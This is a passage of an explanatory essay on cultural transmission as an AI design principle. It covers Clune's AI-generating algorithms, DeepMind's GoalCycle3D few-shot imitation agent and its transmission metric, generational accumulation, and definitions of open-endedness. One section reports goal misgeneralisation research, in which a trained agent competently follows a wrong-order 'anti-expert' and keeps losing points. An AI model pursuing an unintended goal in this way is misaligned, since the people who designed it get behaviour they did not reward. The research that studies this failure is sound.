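# Cultural transmission as a design principle in AI research: few-shot imitation and open-endedness

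## Cultural evolution and the idea of an AI-generating algorithm

Cultural transmission is the passing of knowledge or skills from one individual to another through social learning. Biologists and anthropologists study it in people and other animals, and some AI researchers now treat it as a design principle. In fields such as arithmetic and farming, each generation learns what the last one knew and adds to it, so the total grows well past what any single person could discover. A population of machines that learned from one another in this way might keep improving without engineers having to design each improvement.

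In *AI-GAs*, Jeff Clune (2019), a computer scientist then at Uber AI Labs, proposed that researchers look for an "AI-generating algorithm", an algorithm that itself learns how to produce general AI (roughly, AI at least as smart as humans). Four years later, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind trained agents to copy a demonstrator in tasks the agents had never seen. *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* presented this as a step towards using cultural evolution to produce general AI.

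### Five terms and a loaf of bread

The literature relies on five terms that are easy to confuse. A girl who grows up in a house where her grandmother bakes can serve as an example.

*Social learning* is the widest term. Bhoopchand and colleagues define it as learning assisted by contact with other agents. For example, a girl learns that dough rises well on the shelf above the stove because her grandmother always keeps her bowl there. The girl hasn't copied any movement or been taught anything, but she wouldn't have found this out without her grandmother.

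*The functions of imitative behaviour in humans* (Farmer, Ciaunica and Hamilton, 2018) adopts a definition on which an action is *imitation* if seeing someone else move leads the copier's own body to repeat the pattern of that movement, part for part. The girl imitates her grandmother when she folds the dough and gives it a quarter turn with the same hand movements. If she had seen only the finished loaf and got the same shape with a pot lid, psychologists would call it emulation. Imitation need not teach anything, since she may also copy her grandmother's frown while kneading, which doesn't make her a better baker. Imitation is hard because of the "correspondence problem" of turning the sight of another body moving into commands to one's own muscles.

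*Cultural transmission* has happened when someone learns a skill from another person and retains it. For example, a girl who has learned to bake a loaf of bread from someone else bakes it a month later in a different kitchen, with nobody to copy. She might have learned by imitation, by being told how, or from a recipe card.

*Cumulative culture* develops over repeated transmission, as people keep what they inherit and add to it. The girl keeps the recipe but starts resting the dough overnight in a cold larder, and her son keeps both and starts baking under a lid. After enough generations, the family makes a bread that none of its members would have invented in a lifetime. A family that passed down the same recipe unchanged for two centuries would be transmitting culture but not accumulating it.

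*Cultural evolution* describes change across a whole population. The village has dozens of recipes. Cooks vary them, neighbours copy some more than others, and children inherit them by learning instead of by genes, so the mix changes over time. It doesn't necessarily improve, since the village may lose its best bread when the only person who can make it dies.

Such losses and gains are central to the work of the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, whose book *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) influenced much of the AI work. Henrich claims that human ability rests more on accumulated culture than on individual brainpower. His best-known evidence concerns European explorers who starved in places where the local people lived well. The explorers were as intelligent as the locals but lacked their inherited knowledge of what to eat and how to prepare it. Population size also matters on this view. *Autocurricula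 and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) cites Henrich's earlier study of Tasmania for the point that a large population is better protected against the death of a single master artisan. Brains still matter, because culture can build up only in a species able to learn from others, and the same condition applies when the learners are machines.

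### Where trial and error gets stuck

Most of the agents discussed here learn by reinforcement learning, or trial and error aimed at collecting more reward. An *episode* is one attempt from start to finish, like one play of a video game. A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what the agent observes into its next action. Training changes the policy to make actions that led to reward more likely.

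The method needs some reward to start from, but in many tasks random behaviour never earns any, which is known as the exploration problem. In a 2023 talk, *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning via Quality Diversity, Open-Ended and AI-Generating Algorithms*, Clune gave two examples from old Atari games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player earns nothing until they make a long run of correct moves and pick up a key, and for years learning programs scored close to zero. In Pitfall, almost everything a beginner does loses points, so the programs learned to stand still.

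A demonstrator is an obvious solution, because a player who has watched someone else fetch the key does not need to find it by chance. One reason Bhoopchand and colleagues give for studying cultural transmission is that human behaviour is very informative where reward is rare, and a small amount of it is easy to obtain.

### Three paths to general AI

Clune's 2019 paper is about the broader problem of how to build general AI. He thought the field was following a laborious approach, which he called the manual path, of discovering the building blocks of intelligence one at a time and then combining them. His very partial list of candidate blocks has dozens of items, including convolution (a way of processing images), attention mechanisms and planning algorithms. The most ambitious attempts he knew of had combined between six and thirteen. He thought combining hundreds might take a dedicated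 team on the scale of the Apollo programme, but academic science rewards small groups that publish several papers a year.

Clune gave less space to the "mimic path", on which neuroscientists copy an animal brain in as much detail as they can. His example is Henry Markram's Blue Brain project. He expected this path to be slow because it gives up the efficiency of abstraction. Researchers following it would simulate a piece of cortex in detail even if a simple network could do the same work.

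In the AI-GA approach, researchers build as little as possible by hand. A compute-intensive outer process searches for good learners and produces an agent that learns new things quickly. Clune divides the work into three "pillars".

- **Learning architectures.** An algorithm searches for the layout of the neural network. By 2019 such searches had already produced networks that beat the best human designs on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test.
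- **Learning the learning algorithms.** In one version, an outer loop tunes the weights of a network with memory until the activity inside that network amounts to a learning procedure of its own. On simple tasks, networks trained like this worked out when to try something new and when to stick with what paid.
- **Generating learning environments.** Clune and colleagues trained one network to invent training data for another. The invented images looked like nothing a person would recognise, yet the student network learned to read real handwritten digits from them, four times faster than from real examples. POET, a program that invents obstacle courses while training simulated robots to cross them, belongs here as well.

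Clune considers generating environments the hardest of these and the least studied. Rewarding environments for making their inhabitants more intelligent would not be enough, because a measure of general intelligence gives no guidance at the start. Clune borrows an example from Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman to illustrate this: nobody could breed bacteria into humans by selecting the ones that did best on IQ tests, because every bacterium would score zero. He therefore favours a system that keeps producing new challenges and solutions to them, expecting that general intelligence will eventually appear among the solutions.

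### The case for it, and the bill

Clune's argument starts from the history of machine learning. In computer vision, programmers first tried to write the rules for seeing by hand, and failed. They then designed detectors for edges and textures and let a learning algorithm decide how to use them. From about 2012, with enough data and computing power, neural networks learned the whole task from raw images and did it better. Clune sees the same sequence in speech and translation, and expects learning algorithms themselves to be learned instead of designed by hand.

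Learned features did replace hand-made ones, but people still chose the network, the training method and the images. Concluding that learning will also replace the researcher is an extrapolation, and Clune partly concedes this. He accepts that an AI-GA would need its own building blocks, and bets only that it would need fewer of them. He also expected hand-built systems to be more useful in the near to middle term, as hand-made detectors had been before 2012.

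His next argument is what he calls an existence proof. Darwinian evolution, a simple and unintelligent procedure, produced the human mind. No other route to general intelligence has that kind of record. But this is a single case, and a biased one, since anyone who asks the question must live on a planet where evolution succeeded, however rarely that happens. It shows that evolution can produce general intelligence, but it provides very little evidence about how likely that is or what resources it requires.

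The most serious difficulty with AI-GAs is the amount of computation they need. Evolution on Earth took billions of years and a planet's worth of organisms. Clune predicts, without giving a calculation, that researchers will find out what really drove evolution's success and leave out the rest, which should reduce the computation needed by orders of magnitude. He also argues in favour of AI-GAs that they can use as much computing power as engineers give them, and cites the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that simple methods which exploit growing computation tend to win in the end. But he admits that the manual path uses computation more efficiently, which gives it an advantage while computation is scarce, and that he would be much more confident in AI-GAs if vastly more computation became available tomorrow. Scaling therefore helps AI-GAs only if the computation they need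 becomes feasible before somebody reaches general AI by other means.

Clune rejects the label "evolutionary approach", which readers tend to give the proposal because evolution is so prominent in the argument. The proposal is modeled on evolution, but its outer process need not use mutation and selection. It could instead use gradient-based training, which adjusts a network's weights step by step in the direction that reduces error. He also says that many machine-learning researchers have written off evolutionary methods, and that he did not want the label to make them dismiss the idea.

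### Culture in the place of genes

Biological evolution produces ability slowly. Cultural transmission is faster, but Clune's paper mentions it only in passing, as a "catalyzing force" in imagined populations of agents that share a generated world. Other researchers have made it central to their work.

A few months before Clune's paper, Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind had started from the same shortage of environments, which they call the "problem problem". An agent can become only as clever as its environment requires, and people have to build those environments. In their example, someone alone at a Go board, trying to enclose as much territory as possible with black stones, soon learns to line the edge and then has nothing left to learn. With an opponent playing white, the game can occupy millions of people for millennia. Other learners create new problems, because whenever one improves,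 the rest have to adapt. Leibo and colleagues call the resulting sequence of challenges an autocurriculum.

Competition can also cycle without progress. In rock-paper-scissors, every strategy loses to another, so a population may keep learning and forgetting the same strategies forever. Other animals have autocurricula too, yet no other ape has built a city. Leibo and colleagues suggest that an exceptionally long cultural memory made the difference for humans. Useful innovations spread and persist, the population grows, and a larger population both competes harder and forgets less. Much like Henrich, they argue that the achievements we credit to human intelligence, such as going to the moon, belong more to communities and cultures than to individuals. On this view, a research programme that reproduces only the faculties of one mind is probably incomplete. They left open how to set up this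 loop of innovation and population growth in a computer.

Bhoopchand and colleagues explicitly take up the idea of using cultural evolution as an AI-generating algorithm, citing Clune and also Leibo and colleagues. They cite Henrich for the claim that cultural evolution is arguably the fastest known process for generating intelligence. They contribute one component, an agent that can learn from a demonstrator. They describe transmission as necessary but possibly not sufficient for cultural evolution, since a population also needs variation and some way of choosing whom to copy.

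Culture is a weaker existence proof than biology, though, because human culture began only after genetic evolution had shaped the brain over a very long time. The speed of cultural evolution is therefore the speed of only the last stage in the development of human intelligence. Using culture to make AI first requires a capable social learner, which can be trained from scratch, as the DeepMind team did, or built from existing human knowledge.

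### The guess of 2019 after language models

In 2019 Clune thought it more likely than not that the AI-GA path would reach general AI first, though he stressed how uncertain he was. The strongest systems since then have instead been language models, which start by learning from an enormous quantity of human-written text.

In 2022, Clune and colleagues at OpenAI released VPT, a program that learned to play the building game Minecraft from online video. They first trained a small model to infer which keys a player had pressed from the frames before and after, then used its guesses to label ordinary footage as training data. UBC Computer Science (2022) reported that after training on 70,000 hours of this video, VPT could fell trees, saw planks and make a crafting table, a sequence of about 1,000 actions that is nearly impossible to learn by reinforcement learning from scratch. *Open-Endedness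 is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) quotes Clune's more general statement from December 2022 that discoverers succeed by "standing on the shoulders of giant human datasets".

The remark was also Clune's answer to the question of how much computing power his approach would need. At a 2019 conference, a fellow debater had asked how he would manage without a planet-sized computer. In the 2023 talk, Clune replied that better abstractions would help, as would not having to evolve species such as the platypus along the way, but he put most weight on using human data, which he cheerfully called cheating. The agent learns what humanity already knows and explores from there.

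The guess has done badly in its pure form. People designed the architecture and training recipe behind today's leading systems, which were not produced by an algorithm that "bootstraps itself up from scratch." Clune wrote in 2019 that no amount of self-play at Go would yield an agent that could write poetry, which is still true. He looked to generated environments for that breadth, but it came from human writing. He did suggest that an environment generator might have access to the internet, but as one way among others to speed things up.

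A looser form of Clune's guess is hard to refute. Language models contain few hand-made parts compared with his long list and learned nearly everything else from data, much as his reading of history would lead one to expect. He had also written that if the manual path turned out to need only a few simple principles, it would look more like an AI-GA, so even that path's success could count in favor of his forecast. In May 2026, announcing Recursive, a company he co-founded to build AI that experiments on how to improve itself, Clune referred back to the 2019 paper and again called this likely the fastest path. His position gets some support from Hughes and colleagues, who point out that the stock of good human text is finite and that a system trained on a fixed collection will not discover new knowledge without end just because the collection gets bigger. On that view, human data is a starting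 point, and continued discovery requires something like Clune's outer process.

### Is training on human text cultural transmission?

A language model learns by predicting the next word in text that people wrote. This is cultural transmission in the broad sense of the term, because knowledge passes from the writers to the model. Such transmission can happen through text alone, as when a girl bakes from the recipe card of a great-grandmother she never met.

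Bhoopchand and colleagues allow for this usage. They describe training by imitation learning, in which a network learns from recorded demonstrations, as itself a process of cultural transmission. Next-word prediction is the same procedure applied to text, and Clune explains VPT by comparing the two. VPT predicts a player's next action as a language model predicts the next word.

The DeepMind team set out to measure something narrower. In their sense, transmission occurs in a trained agent whose weights no longer change. The agent meets a task it has never seen, an expert shows the solution, and the agent's score rises and stays up after the expert has gone. The team tests on held-out tasks because an agent that had memorised its routes in training could otherwise appear to be learning from the expert during the test. Training a language model on text does not fit this description, because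 the gain comes from changing the weights over a long training run and no demonstrator arrives or leaves.

A trained model comes closer to cultural transmission when a user shows it a few worked examples and it handles a new case in the same way, without any change to its weights. But the examples normally stay in the model's context throughout, and the improvement disappears if the user starts a new session without them.

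## Few-shot imitation: how DeepMind's agents learn from a demonstrator

Most machine copying happens during training, for example when an agent learns from recorded demonstrations (imitation learning) or a network learns to match the outputs of another trained network (policy distillation). These methods work well on individual tasks, but an agent that has learned one route from recordings can follow only that route. If the route changes, engineers usually have to make new recordings and retrain the agent.

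Bhoopchand and colleagues wanted their trained agent to be capable of few-shot imitation, which means copying a behaviour in a new task after seeing it once or a few times, with no further training. They rewarded the agent only for solving the task, so it would learn to copy only if copying helped it do so.

### An earlier version on a grid

In *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2020) had already put novice and expert agents together on a small grid. The grid held three identical goal tiles. Agents earned a point for each tile they visited in the right order and lost 1.5 points for each mistake, but nothing on the grid showed the order. The experts had learned to work out the order, and the novices could see them move.

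Novices trained with ordinary reinforcement learning didn't learn from the experts. Every one of them learned to touch one tile, which always gave a point, and then stop. This happened because the method multiplies each adjustment to the policy by the reward that followed, so if a novice watches a perfect demonstration and earns nothing, its policy stays the same. Ndousse and colleagues therefore also trained the novices to predict what they would see next. Doing this well requires some model of what the experts will do, so the novices now learned from watching them even in episodes without reward. Most of these novices outscored the experts. They waited for an expert to find the order and take the penalties along the way, and then followed it.

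When the experts were absent, the novices mostly stopped attempting the task. Adding solo episodes to training taught them to play the three-tile game alone, but they still could not watch an expert follow a new tile order and then continue from memory once the expert was out of sight. Bhoopchand and colleagues set out to add that ability.

### GoalCycle3D

The DeepMind team rebuilt the grid game as GoalCycle3D, a simulated three-dimensional field with bumpy ground, obstacles and coloured spheres. A player has to visit the spheres repeatedly in a hidden cyclic order. It earns 1 point for the first sphere it enters and for each correct sphere after that. It loses 1 point for a wrong sphere, then continues as if that sphere had been its first. It earns nothing for re-entering the sphere it has just left. Agents perceive the field through a simulated laser scanner with a 14 × 14 grid of rays,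 which detect what they hit and how far away it is.

There are (n − 1)! different cycles through n spheres, since a cycle has no starting point. The game rewards only one of them and its reverse, so a random guess succeeds with probability 2/(n − 1)!, which is 1/3 for four spheres, 1/12 for five and 1/60 for six. The order and the positions both change from episode to episode, so a route memorised in training is useless. A player can find the order by experimenting and being penalised for mistakes, or by watching an expert. In training, the experts were scripted bots that were given the correct order.

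### The transmission metric

To measure how much an agent gains from the expert, the team runs it under three conditions. The expert stays for the whole episode (the agent's score is then A_full), leaves halfway through (A_half) or never appears (A_solo). E is the expert's own score. The metric, CT, is the average of two gains, each as a share of E:

CT = ½ × (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ × (A_half − A_solo)/E

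If the expert scores 20, an agent that can only follow also scores 20 when the expert stays, but it scores 10 when the expert leaves halfway and 0 alone. Its CT is ½ × 20/20 + ½ × 10/20, or 0.75. The table compares this agent with three other idealised agents.

| Agent | A_full | A_half | A_solo | CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows, then forgets | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Follows and remembers | 20 | 20 | 0 | 1 |
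| Solves the game alone | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Never learned to play | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two agents get the same CT, although one plays perfectly and the other can't play at all, because CT measures how much an agent relies on the expert, not how competent it is. An agent's CT therefore falls as it learns to play without the expert.

The metric also does not separate following from remembering. An agent that scores 16 with the expert present throughout and 14 when the expert leaves gets 0.75, the same as the pure follower, though it clearly remembers something. The team acknowledged this weakness in its preprint, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2022), and tested recall separately.

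### What the recipe needs

The team calls its method MEDAL-ADR, for memory, expert, dropout, attention loss and automatic domain randomisation. To find out which components matter, the researchers removed them in turn and retrained the agent from ten random starting points each time. They tested every component except domain randomisation on five-sphere games in small, almost empty worlds.

The agent's memory comes from an LSTM, a network that carries information forward from one moment to the next. When the team replaced it with an equally large network without memory, the agent scored zero. The agent also scored zero without an expert, because it learned to stay away from the spheres, much as the Atari programs learned to stand still in Pitfall.

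The attention loss is an extra training objective that requires the agent to estimate the other player's position relative to its own. It serves the same purpose as next-moment prediction in the grid experiments. The program uses the true position only during training, to measure the estimate's error, so the finished agent doesn't need it. Without this objective, the agent ignored the expert and again scored zero.

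That result bears on how much of imitation engineers have to build in. Leibo, Köster and colleagues (2022) argued in *What is the simplest model that can account for high-fidelity imitation?* that very little is necessary, since imitation can emerge from trial and error in the right environments. The DeepMind agent also learned to imitate by trial and error, but only after its designers gave it a strong hint about where to look. Bhoopchand and colleagues suspect that a simpler environment or a stronger learning algorithm might make the hint unnecessary. They also note that human infants show a similar attentional bias very early.

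Expert dropout hides the expert for parts of an episode. At every step, there is a small probability that a visible expert vanishes or a hidden one returns. In the final agent's training, this worked out to between 2 and 40 switches in an average episode of 1,800 steps. An agent that remembers the order can keep collecting rewards while the expert is hidden, so training favours memory. The agent trained without dropout also learned to follow the expert, and needed less experience according to the preprint, but it lost the route as soon as the expert left.

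Automatic domain randomisation makes the training worlds harder as the agent improves. It controls seven settings, including the size of the world, the density of obstacles, the speed of the bot and the rate of dropout. A setting's range widens when CT at the edge of the range rises above 0.85 and shrinks when it drops below 0.75. This keeps the tasks hard enough that the agent still benefits from watching the expert. In simple worlds, agents can learn to copy without automatic domain randomisation. In complex ones, an agent that faced the hardest settings from the start hardly learned, and one trained on an unchanging mixture of easy and hard worlds also did worse than one trained with the full method.

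The agents copy a demonstrator quickly, but only after long training. Bhoopchand and colleagues trained their best agent for more than 300 hours at about four million steps an hour, or over a billion steps in total.

### From following to experimenting

The team watched the skill develop in a simple setting, with four spheres in an empty 20 × 20 metre world and no domain randomisation. The agent first learned to move around, and earned little. Then it began to follow the bot, and CT climbed to 0.75, the value for pure following. Next it learned to continue round the cycle when the bot disappeared, and CT approached 1. Finally, CT fell back towards 0 while the score kept rising, because the agent no longer needed the bot. It tried spheres, inferred the order from the rewards and ran the cycle more efficiently than the bot.

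The agent's advantage over its demonstrator was modest. For ease of programming, the bot always ran through the centre of each sphere, although touching the edge is enough to score. It is more important that the agent learned to experiment at all. An agent trained alone never scored in this game, so following the expert had brought this one to a point where it could learn by trial and error. Bhoopchand and colleagues stress that social learning alone did not produce the experimentation, which also required further reinforcement learning.

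The final MEDAL-ADR agent, used in the main tests, never reached this independence and can't solve the game without a demonstrator. Domain randomisation keeps making the worlds harder, and in a run where it controlled only world size, CT stayed above 0.7 to the end. One agent improved on its teacher in a single simple setting and a different one copied in a wide range of worlds, but cumulative culture would need both abilities in the same population.

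### Testing the finished agent

For the recall test, the team divided a long episode into ten trials of 900 steps. The expert was present only in the first trial, and the world and the order stayed the same in all ten. The MEDAL-ADR agent kept scoring well for several trials after the expert left, although it had never trained on episodes longer than two trials. The agent trained without dropout could not keep going through the second trial.

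An agent might also do better when an expert is present without using what the expert shows it. To rule this out, the team borrowed the two-action test, which psychologists used on budgerigars in the 1960s. Half the subjects see one solution to a problem, half see another that is equally effective, and the experimenters check whether each subject uses the one it saw. In GoalCycle3D, the two solutions are the rewarded cycle and its reverse. In 1,000 trials, every correct cycle the agent completed went in the direction the expert had shown. This is the strongest evidence in the paper that information passes from the expert to the agent, because the expert's presence alone would not favour one direction.

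The agent also coped with worlds it had not trained on, including some with settings up to 20% outside the training range. Its performance declined gradually as worlds got larger and each lap took longer to watch and remember. In flat, empty worlds, it remembered every type of five-sphere route perfectly. With six spheres, more than it had seen in training, it remembered routes that didn't cross themselves, but on more tangled routes it could follow the expert but not reliably continue alone.

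The researchers then trained a small classifier to tell from the agent's memory whether the expert was present. It put more than 90% of its weight on a few of the 512 memory units. The activity of these "social neurons" changes sharply when the expert vanishes. An agent trained without the attention loss had no social neurons. The researchers also found a "goal neuron" that fires while the agent is inside a sphere, whether or not the sphere gave a reward. As a check, they scrambled the social neurons' values before feeding them to the classifier. This tests where the information is stored, but it doesn't show that the agent uses it to navigate.

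The evidence about human demonstrators is more limited. The only human expert was a member of the research team. The researchers recorded this person playing each test task alone, knowing the correct order, and replayed the recording as a co-player that the agent could not bump into. CT reached 0.85 with these recordings on four-sphere games and was lower on five-sphere games. The agent had trained only with bots, so this result shows transfer to a different style of movement, but the team accepts that one player can't support statistical claims about people in general.

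It is also unclear whether the agent remembers the order of the spheres or just a path across the ground. To tell these apart, the team suggests moving the spheres when the expert leaves while keeping their order the same.

### Copying the wrong demonstration

If the expert visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent copies that order and keeps to it after the expert has left. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) paired the agent with an "anti-expert" that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it and repeatedly lost points, even though it receives its own reward as an input and so had the information it needed to stop.

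Shah and colleagues class this as goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues an unintended goal despite being rewarded for the right behaviour. During training, following the expert meant visiting the spheres in the right order, so the reward could not favour one goal over the other. Competence makes the failure worse, because an agent that skilfully follows the anti-expert scores well below one that stands still or moves at random, which usually scores 0 or 1. By contrast, when the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it only got stuck near the edge of the map.

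In the preprint's tests, the agent could still learn and recall the route when up to about 30% of the expert's movement was noise, although it had never trained with a noisy expert. Bhoopchand and colleagues expect that training with a variety of experts, including some with different aims, would teach an agent whom to copy and when to explore for itself, but they didn't test this. Agents in the grid experiments had changed colour from red to blue as they earned rewards, whereas the GoalCycle3D agent could not see how well its demonstrator was scoring.

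### Beyond one game

Bhoopchand and colleagues ask whether their recipe would be sufficient in other environments, and answer with a "qualified no". They expect similar methods to work on other tasks that consist of a repeated sequence of choices, such as cooking or finding one's way. But the method needs an expert that the agent can see and the trainers can hide, and a program that can generate endless variations of the task. Learning is also easier in GoalCycle3D because a first reward is easy to find, episodes are short, mistakes are reversible, and nothing requires fine control of the hands.

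Ye, Tao and Jaques (2025), in *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning*, applied the CT formula in a world resembling Minecraft, where agents gather materials and make tools, and got values close to zero. They did not test the full recipe, since they used the older prediction objective from the grid experiments and compared agents trained with and without a visible expert instead of testing one trained agent under different conditions. Agents also had little to gain from copying the expert, which averaged 15.84 achievements per episode, while agents that never saw it averaged 15.44. Even a perfect copier would have had a CT of only about 0.025. The agents did benefit from one another in a different way. In more than 90% of the cases where an agent used a crafting table, another agent had built it.

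Other researchers have moved from small agents trained from scratch to large pretrained models, which receive demonstrations as part of their input. In this approach, called in-context imitation, the weights also stay fixed. In *LMAct*, Ruoss, Pardo and colleagues (2024) gave leading language models of the time up to 512 complete demonstrations of games such as chess and tic-tac-toe. The models rarely reached the expert's level, and extra demonstrations often made little difference. Almost all could replay a single demonstration from the same starting position, so the difficulty lay in applying demonstrations to new positions. Those models are now long out of date, but the distinction between repeating a demonstration and learning from it still applies.

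By 2026 much of this work had moved to robots. *ContextFlow* (2026) describes a system that learns from demonstrations in its input. On arrangements it had not seen, it matched large models that engineers had fine-tuned for the task. The tests went beyond GoalCycle3D by including real two-armed robots doing work that needs fine control.

In another respect, many of these robots have an easier problem than the DeepMind agent, because they don't have to translate the sight of another body into movements of their own. *ICLR* (2026) describes a common approach in which a person steers the robot by remote control, and the recorded camera images, joint positions and actions serve as the demonstration. Some other systems do learn from videos of people. The same paper notes that copying actions can fail in a cluttered scene, where one movement may fit several goals, and proposes that the robot should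 reason about what the demonstrator intended.

A model given a demonstration won't necessarily use it well. *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* (2026) cites a finding that a single demonstration brought no overall gain when a language model controlled the robot directly. Most systems show the demonstration once, at the start, but a robot may make hundreds of decisions in an episode. The paper's own method therefore also chooses which part to show and when. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning for Robots*, recommend a basic check that resembles the two-action test, which is to change only the demonstration and see whether the robot's behaviour changes to match.

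Language-model agents can do worse when they can watch others. In *From Solo to Social Learning* (2026), agents chose among slot machines with unknown payouts, and some could observe their peers. Those agents converged on the good machines that others had found and stopped trying new ones. Some also spent so long reasoning about whom to watch that they ran out of budget before playing. With the model Qwen, agents that could observe others completed a play in 81% of rounds, compared with 98% for agents on their own. The researchers tried a separate remedy for each problem, but neither removed the disadvantage for all three models they tested. GPT-OSS agents that could observe others still did worse than solo agents with the remedy for unfinished plays, and Qwen agents still did slightly worse with the remedy for lack of exploration.

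## Accumulation over generations and open-endedness

No other agent learns from the GoalCycle3D agent, so its CT score measures only one step of transmission. Culture accumulates only if agents that learn from others are then learned from in turn, and pass on more than they received.

In *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024) had each generation of agents learn from the one before. Their test was demanding because it had to account for the fact that later generations might do better simply by having more total experience behind them.

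### Several short lives against one long one

Suppose there are G generations, each with a lifetime of length T. Cook and colleagues count accumulation as successful only if the last generation outscores a single learner that had all of that time to itself:

R_T(π_G | π_(G−1), …, π_1) > R_(G·T)(π_1)

Here R is the score on new environments and π is a policy. In one experiment, each generation trained for 100,000 steps, so five generations had to beat a single agent trained for 500,000 steps.

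The researchers built two versions of accumulation. In *in-context accumulation*, a lifetime is one episode of several trials, during which the weights are frozen and only the agent's memory changes. In *in-weights accumulation*, a lifetime is a whole training run, and each generation starts from random weights. They compare the first to the growth of knowledge and the second to the growth of skill.

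Agents in the first version must already know how to learn from others, so they train beside an "oracle", a demonstrator with access to the solution. The chance of seeing the oracle falls from 1 in the first trial to 0 in the last, so the agent must manage without it, as with expert dropout. The researchers also corrupt the oracle's information so that it makes mistakes. After training, they remove the oracle, and each new generation watches the previous one repeat its final trial. In the second version, the previous generation acts in the world where the new one trains, and gradually disappears from view. Neither version rewards imitation.

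The simplest of the three tasks is to guess a hidden sequence of up to 24 digits. The second adapts the grid game that preceded GoalCycle3D. An agent that knows the order in that game can only repeat it, so later generations have nothing to improve. Cook and colleagues therefore replaced the cycle with a sequence that doesn't repeat. The third is the travelling-salesperson problem, in which an agent must find a short route through every city, but with some or all of the cities' positions hidden.

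Accumulating agents outscored lone learners on all three tasks. In the digit task with retraining, they beat a lone agent trained for five lifetimes after just one generation of accumulation. The in-context result on the salesperson task is weaker evidence, because the agent trained for long lifetimes made no meaningful progress, so the comparison uses one trained for short lifetimes.

Demonstrators that were too accurate harmed accumulation, whereas in ordinary imitation learning better demonstrations produce better pupils. In the digit task, agents trained with near-perfect oracles relied on copying and didn't learn to explore, while agents trained with very erratic ones never learned to copy. On the grid, where following another agent is harder to learn, the best oracles were more accurate than in the digit task but still imperfect. The DeepMind agent trained with bots that made no mistakes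 about the order, and it later followed an anti-expert into repeated losses.

Part of the benefit in the retraining version comes from starting each new generation with new weights. This avoids primacy bias, the tendency of networks to settle too early on what they learn first. Cook and colleagues checked this by resetting some layers of a single agent's network partway through training. The resets also helped, but combining them with generations worked best.

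On the salesperson task with retraining, agents overtook the lone learner after two generations and then improved little. In the grid task, the program picks the best performer of each generation and shows it to the next, whereas people and animals have to work out whom to copy, using cues such as prestige. In the digit task, agents could see the whole previous generation, but the in-context version still sorted its members by performance. The criterion also counts how long a generation lives but not how many members it has, even though choosing the best of several members is itself an advantage.

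### Novel and learnable

Unlike a culture that stops improving after two generations, human technology has kept producing surprises for millennia. Researchers call this kind of process open-ended. In 2024, Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind defined the term using an observer who watches a system produce a series of things, or "artifacts", and tries to predict the next ones.

Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting artifact T after seeing the artifacts up to time t. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

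- **Novelty.** For every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. However much the observer has seen, something harder to predict is still to come.
- **Learnability.** Whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Seeing more of the history always makes a given artifact easier to predict.

E stands for the average over random outcomes. The observer's choice of error measure determines what counts as interesting, so a system can be open-ended for one observer and not for another. For example, a series of aircraft designs may be open-ended for an engineering student, but not for a mouse, which could learn nothing from it, or for an alien who knew all of aerodynamics and would find nothing new.

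A television showing random static fails the test for open-endedness because the viewer soon learns the statistical pattern of the static, and the prediction error then stops growing. If someone keeps switching the set to arbitrary new kinds of noise, the novelty continues, but the viewer can't use past channels to predict the next one. AlphaGo, which learned the board game Go largely by playing itself, passes the test with human players as observers, but only within Go, because it kept finding moves they didn't expect but could learn from.

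POET invents obstacle courses for simulated robots. It pairs each robot with a course and makes small random changes to the courses, so new courses are novel but similar enough to earlier ones to be learnable. It also moves robots between courses, so a skill learned on one can help on another, and robots eventually cross courses that direct training can't solve. Novelty runs out once the robots can cross every terrain the program can describe.

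AdA, a DeepMind agent from 2023, trained in a three-dimensional world with 25 billion possible task variants, and a program kept selecting the variants AdA could learn most from. A human observer would have seen new abilities for about a month of training before the novelty levelled off, because the tasks and the agent's network were limited. Hughes and colleagues therefore call AdA "finitely" open-ended.

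Cook's agents reach a limit much sooner. If each generation's behaviour is treated as an artifact, an observer who knows the digit task can predict that recall will lengthen until it reaches 24 digits and then stay there. The salesperson task has a shortest route, which no generation can improve on. Each generation keeps what it inherits and adds to it, so the agents do accumulate improvements, but only up to the limit set by the task.

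### Two claims from 2024

Hughes and colleagues also argued that the foundation models of the time were not open-ended. They compared a model trained on a fixed collection of data to the television with static, because an observer who can model the collection will eventually find nothing new in the output. In their view, people might not notice this because the collection is too large for anyone to remember, but it showed in narrow tasks such as planning, where the models struggled to find new, correct solutions. They also claimed that improvement from scaling up passive training alone would soon plateau.

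Since then, AI systems have solved long-open problems in mathematics. A proof that solves such a problem nearly meets the definition's requirements for a single artifact, because it is hard to predict and can be checked and understood once found.

Such results overturn the observation that models can't discover anything when given a narrow task. They don't refute the formal argument, because Hughes and colleagues allowed that a model might recombine ideas in its context without end if something outside it could tell valid results from invalid ones. Mathematics has such a check. The results also don't show endless novelty, since people posed the problems. The forecast about scaling is hard to assess because developers didn't rely on passive training alone. They also used reinforcement learning and gave models more time to reason.

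### Notes left for the next generation

Language models offer a different way to build a machine culture, because agents can write things down. *TerraLingua* (2026), from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, describes a simulated world of such agents. Twenty agents, all run by the same language model with fixed weights, start on a 50 × 50 grid. They must find food, can reproduce, and live for at most 100 steps. An agent carries only a short memory from step to step, but it can leave text artifacts, such as maps, plans and rules, which others can read, rewrite or destroy after it dies.

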